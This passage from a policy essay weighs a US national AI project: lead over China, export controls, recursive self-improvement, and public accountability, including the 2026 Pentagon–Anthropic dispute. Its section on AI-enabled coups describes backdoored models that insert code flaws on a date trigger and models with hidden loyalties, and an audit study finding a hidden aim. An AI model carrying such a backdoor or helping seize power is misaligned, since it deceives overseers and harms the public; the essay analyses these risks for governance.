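The average is also a poor guide for the project's director. In the example, the lead is either seven months or one month, and the director may not know which because a theft can go unnoticed. A director who assumed a seven-month lead and paused for three months of safety work would have a 30 percent chance of ending up two months behind China.

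Several of the security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed expect a rival to wait until an American laboratory is close to superintelligence, steal what it needs, and then sabotage the laboratory while finishing the work itself. If they are right, a security failure in the last month could lose the lead even after years of good security.

### Slowing China down

A state can also prolong its lead by slowing its rival, which is one purpose of export controls on chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again.

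Harris and Harris cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who called these controls the main limit on Chinese progress. They also describe how Chinese companies get round the controls by setting up new subsidiaries that aren't on the American blacklist. The chipmaker SMIC had two factories joined by a bridge for carrying silicon wafers, and the rules restricted only one of them. Harris and Harris would replace the blacklist with a list of approved buyers. They also objected to a rule that capped many countries' imports at 50,000 advanced chips but didn't count orders below 1,700 chips. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025, a month after their report.

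The number of chips that Washington licenses is a poor measure of how much compute China has, because it leaves out smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips. Bessent's account of China's small H200 orders suggests that controls may slow China now while giving it a stronger reason to build factories that the United States can't cut off.

Chip export controls also offer less protection once a model's weights have been stolen. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so China could use stolen weights almost at once, though a shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run. Harris and Harris therefore want the United States to keep a large advantage in the compute it uses to run models. None of this requires a national project, since the government can restrict chip exports no matter who trains American models.

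### Whether a lead grows by itself

A month's lead is worth more the faster AI develops. Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. At that speed, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace, and might be decisive.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether AI research could speed up in this way. A better model helps researchers find better algorithms, which then produce a better model. But ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement can take more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, this happens when

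*return to research* × *research gain from a better model* × *capability gain from better algorithms* > 1.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

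They think the actual figure is lower. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive, whereas in early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI helped much. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The strength of the feedback is then about 0.6, well short of 1. By the same equations, this would still more than double the long-run growth that comes from adding researchers and chips, but progress would slow if their numbers stopped growing.

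This estimate is very rough. Staff probably overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the true figure lower than 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have been worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

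An acceleration could also stop early. If training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that stage's compute to zero would only halve the total. Some better algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a leader with good ideas would still need more chips. AI might also improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without getting much better at work that matters in a war.

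Two papers from October 2026 give reasons not to treat a rise in AI-written code as proof that a lead will compound. The definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires more than faster research. A system has to help build a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, and such gains have to continue from one system to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates useful research assistance from a reliable process of self-improvement that needs little human direction, and treats the second as uncertain. Neither paper provides a new measurement of how much AI progress speeds up further progress.

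Even a real acceleration wouldn't necessarily add months to a lead. If China followed the same path four months later, it would stay four months behind, although the difference in ability would grow while both were speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power. To widen the gap in months as well, the leader would need something China couldn't copy, such as a much larger supply of chips.

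Theft would become much more damaging too, because the thief would also get the AI that does the research. In the invented example, theft reduces a lead of seven months to one. If research were running at ten times its old pace, those six lost months would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Security would then be worth a long delay, but it would be too late to start building it. A government that takes this possibility seriously has good reason to begin securing the laboratories now, which it can do at several companies without first deciding whether to merge them.

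## Would the project answer to the public?

Security strict enough to keep spies out of a national project would also keep out journalists, academics and most legislators. This is a problem for the project's supporters, who want it to protect democracy from authoritarian governments or the public from powerful companies. Even if the project stayed ahead of China and kept every company in check, it could stop serving the taxpayers who funded it.

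### How a project could lose touch

A secret project could escape public accountability without anyone planning it. Secrecy limits debate to people with security clearances, whose careers depend on the project they might want to criticise. The Manhattan Project's dissenting scientists had little influence until they could argue in public.

The aim of winning can also crowd out other aims. A director can report the lead over China to the president in months, but privacy and fairness have no comparable measure. If a staff lawyer asks whether a new model should be used to search Americans' messages, a proper answer might take weeks and reduce the lead on which the president will judge the director.

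A centralised project would make outside experts scarce. People who understand frontier models now work for several companies, universities and nonprofits, and many have a professional or commercial reason to find fault with each other's work. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson point out that a merger would leave fewer people with both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. If five independent teams each have a 30 percent chance of noticing that a model secretly favours its developer, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If four of the teams join the project and stop looking, that chance falls to 30 percent. Real teams would often miss the same things, so the true difference would be smaller.

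The public would probably get worse AI as well. Companies sell their good models quickly because a competitor would otherwise take the customers, but a monopoly can wait. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a public model two months behind the best one has about two-thirds as much effective compute, and a model a year behind has a tenth. Hadshar and Davidson see this as a loss of power for everyone outside the project. For example, a newspaper using last year's model would be at a serious disadvantage when investigating a ministry that had this year's.

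They also expect the US government to work closely with AI developers however many there are. But the president has limited time, and officials can work much more closely with one project than with five. A single project would also gain some of the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other.

### Seizing power with AI

In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take power permanently. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, describes three ways AI could make this easier.

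AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back, and members of parliament got into the building and voted within three hours to end martial law. Drones trained to obey the president would have followed his orders. Aschenbrenner takes comfort in officers' ability to refuse illegal orders, but the project he wants would develop the technology to replace those officers.

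Another risk is that someone could train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in every test but serves one person. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that a simple version of this is possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A loyalty that worked in many situations would be harder to create. But if models help to train their successors, someone might have to plant the loyalty only once.

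The third is exclusive access. A leader with sole use of the best model would have the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers, and nobody else could match it. When a company sells its best model, by contrast, its critics can use it too.

The head of a private company could use any of these methods, which is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the state to take over. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would make hidden loyalties and exclusive access more likely, because it would have no Western rival with similar models and no need to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the armed forces than any company is. Nobody has a sound estimate of how likely such a coup is. It would require AI that could replace most soldiers and officials, but a government planning for superintelligence is planning for AI that capable.

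### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gives some evidence on who sets the limits when a government uses AI. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance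 law with AI in mind.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

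No one disputed the Act's power to put government orders first. Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains that the Act also lets the president require companies to accept contracts and allocate their services on conditions he chooses, but that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

If Hegseth had demanded the same model without the two contractual limits, the government could have argued that it wanted an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that it didn't sell such a product to anyone. A federal regulation lets companies reject orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government here. A demand to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like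 a new product. It would also have raised the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of speech.

Hegseth's threat to use the Act could be useful even if his legal case was weak. Refusing an order under the Act can bring criminal penalties, so a company would probably have to comply first and challenge the order in court afterwards. Hegseth eventually chose the other threat.

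### Two laws and two courts

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, even for work unrelated to defence. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

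| Date in 2026 | Court | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one designation while the case went on |
| 8 April | Court of appeals, Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled the orders and the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Court of appeals, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

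In April the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they saw a more serious danger in judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

The final rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the San Francisco case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Washington majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive.

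The courts also read the evidence differently. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. The Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

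They disagreed about the danger too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges suggested at the hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic might be reason enough to exclude the company. Lin replied in effect that every large AI model is a "black box", and that Anthropic could neither alter nor shut down a copy once the military had it. The government dropped its claim that the company could do either. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

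Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that Congress meant the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage. Her objection seems strong, because nearly every supplier decides what its product will and won't do, and on the majority's reading any of those decisions could count as manipulation.

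Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in late November. The designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the department until a court or the Pentagon changes it. The government-wide ban remains blocked.

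### Who should decide on military use

The government's main argument is that voters elect the president and Congress passes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system the armed forces depend on, because a commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work.

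Anthropic replied that the department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. It said it was describing what its product could safely do, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer weakens the charge of a veto, since a company can't block an operation by declining to sell one of several similar products. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers to choose from.

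The charge has more force if a company can decide case by case. Michael told the court that Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. A general would reasonably find that unacceptable, and a clear refusal in the contract would be better. Public accounts also disagree about what the limits are. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those prohibitions go well beyond the two restrictions in Lin's account.

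Limiting the military to "all lawful uses" also restricts it less than the government suggests. Rozenshtein argues that the dispute happened because Congress has not set real rules for military AI. Where there are few legal rules, the phrase lets the executive decide how AI is used. The democratic answer would be a law on autonomous weapons and surveillance that bound both the Pentagon and its suppliers, but neither side could cite one.

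### What the dispute can show about a state project

Because Anthropic was a separate company, the public learned that the government wanted these uses allowed. The company could refuse, explain why and go to court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Within a secret project, the same argument would have happened in private, if at all.

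The dispute also shows how much pressure a state can put on a developer it doesn't own. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about them. Anthropic could resist because most of its revenue came from outside government, but a small defence contractor would probably have given in.

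Anthropic's refusal also did little to stop the uses it objected to, because the government can buy from other companies when only one refuses. Rozenshtein cites reports that other leading companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted them for classified work. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the break with Anthropic.

It is harder to say what would have happened inside a state-owned laboratory, where there would have been no contract to dispute and no separate company to bring a lawsuit. Lin wrote in her order that the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional for the general public. She refused to apply that looser standard to Anthropic because the government had gone well beyond cancelling a contract. Federal researchers who objected to a surveillance tool would be in a weaker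 position than Anthropic was.

However, a public laboratory might never have had this dispute. Congress could have written limits into the law that created it, and civil servants have some legal protection when they report wrongdoing. This single dispute can't show how often state employees would object, or whether anyone would listen.

### Whom the public trusts

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Regulating companies is different from running a laboratory, so the second result is only weak evidence of how much the public would trust a national project.

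In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the best interests of the public. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and about half in the US military. People had less confidence in technology companies, and less still in the civilian government. A project run by the Energy Department might therefore start with less trust than one run by the Pentagon, though a military project would be harder for the public to supervise.

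When Gallup asked in 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, about seven in ten Americans chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies. This suggests people care at least as much about keeping the inspector separate from the developer as about who owns the laboratory.

These surveys all came before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and none asked whether people would accept a single state project with no competitors. Most Americans have probably never thought about it. Answers could change a great deal with the wording, for example if one poll mentioned China and another named the current president.

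### To whom the companies answer

The leaders of AI companies are harder for the public to remove than a president. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. So do Elon Musk at SpaceX, Anthropic's co-founders, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI's board answers to a non-profit foundation.

Companies face outside checks. Customers can leave, competitors can hire their staff, people they harm can sue, and governments can regulate them. A state monopoly would mostly remove the checks from customers and competitors. It would also weaken the check from lawsuits, because people can generally sue the US government for damages only where Congress has allowed it. Regulating the project would mean one part of the government restraining another.

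American voters could vote out the president who ran a state project, which is a stronger power than any customer has over a company. But they get the chance only every four years, have many other issues to weigh, and would know little about a secret project. In 2028, voters might be judging decisions about models that the project had since replaced several times.

The companies have similar voting rules, but they gave different answers to the same demand from the Pentagon. Someone who dislikes one company's decision can use another's model. That option is valuable only while the companies compete and the government doesn't punish those that refuse its demands.

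### Safeguards and who could enforce them

A safeguard for a state project has to keep working once the project has the country's best AI and the president's support. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no plan that comes close to being robust enough. A company that stops selling good models loses its customers, but a monopoly shares its models only as a matter of policy, which the government can reverse.

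Legislative oversight is the most obvious check, because Congress controls the money. That power is strong while the project is still buying chips and electricity each year, but it would weaken if the project could fund itself by selling AI services. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. The limit on income may be the most important, since it would keep the project dependent on a vote in Congress.

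Legislators would also need to know what they were paying for. After abuses by the intelligence agencies came to light in the 1970s, Congress set up permanent committees to supervise them in secret. The committees have uncovered a good deal, but they have met resistance. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that agency staff had improperly gained access to computers used by Senate investigators. A project with far better hacking tools could do the same more easily, and the senators might never find out.

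Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties in a model if they had enough access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer does, and failed. An outside auditor of a state project would therefore need to see the model's weights and training data, which are among the project's most closely guarded secrets.

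The auditor would also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal departments. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who had sued. An auditor who worked for Congress would be safer. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves for fifteen years, and the president can't dismiss him without Congress. But if the project refused to let the auditors in, they would have to go to court, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, as they did in Washington in April.

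Dividing control of the model weights would be harder to ignore, because it works through technology instead of orders. The project could encrypt the weights so that nobody could start a new copy without keys from, say, the project, an official chosen by Congress and a federal judge. But a data centre needs decrypted weights to run the model, which is a weakness of an international version of this scheme and would be a weakness of a domestic one too. The data centre would also need guards, who would probably answer to the president. Divided keys might still help before a crisis, because a leader who wanted to use the model secretly would have to persuade several people or openly seize it.

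The project could publish rules that set out what its AI would refuse to do. One rule might be that the AI never helps anyone, including the project's own leaders, take power illegally. Outsiders could test the version on sale against the rules, but they couldn't test a secret version. This is already a practical problem, because the version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to the government had different safeguards from the commercial one.

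After the September ruling in Washington, the government could call it a supply-chain risk if a contractor trained a military model to refuse certain orders. Congress would therefore have to require the refusals by law, so that the contractor could not be punished for including them. It would also have to give auditors the right to test the versions that the armed forces use.

Having several companies sell access to AI would protect the public in a different way. Hadshar and Davidson describe a small central project that does only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties would then have AI almost as good as the government's. Companies that had built a business on these models would notice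 at once if the supply stopped, and would have the money and the motive to sue, though they still couldn't make the project hand over a model whose existence it had kept secret.

An expiry date would end the project unless its supporters won a vote to renew it, so opponents wouldn't have to win a vote to stop it. Such dates have a mixed record. Congress has extended the Defense Production Act many times since 1950, and the extension in force during the Anthropic dispute ran to September 2026. In 2011 Congress renewed the law that the National Security Agency was using to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and many members didn't know about the collection. Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, revealed it in 2013, and Congress ended it when the law next came up for renewal in 2015.

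For an AI project, the law would have to cover what happens to the models as well as the budget, because the model weights would still exist after the funding stopped and the employees left. Congress could require the project to hand over or destroy the weights on a fixed date, with congressional auditors watching. The auditors would have to be able to count the copies.
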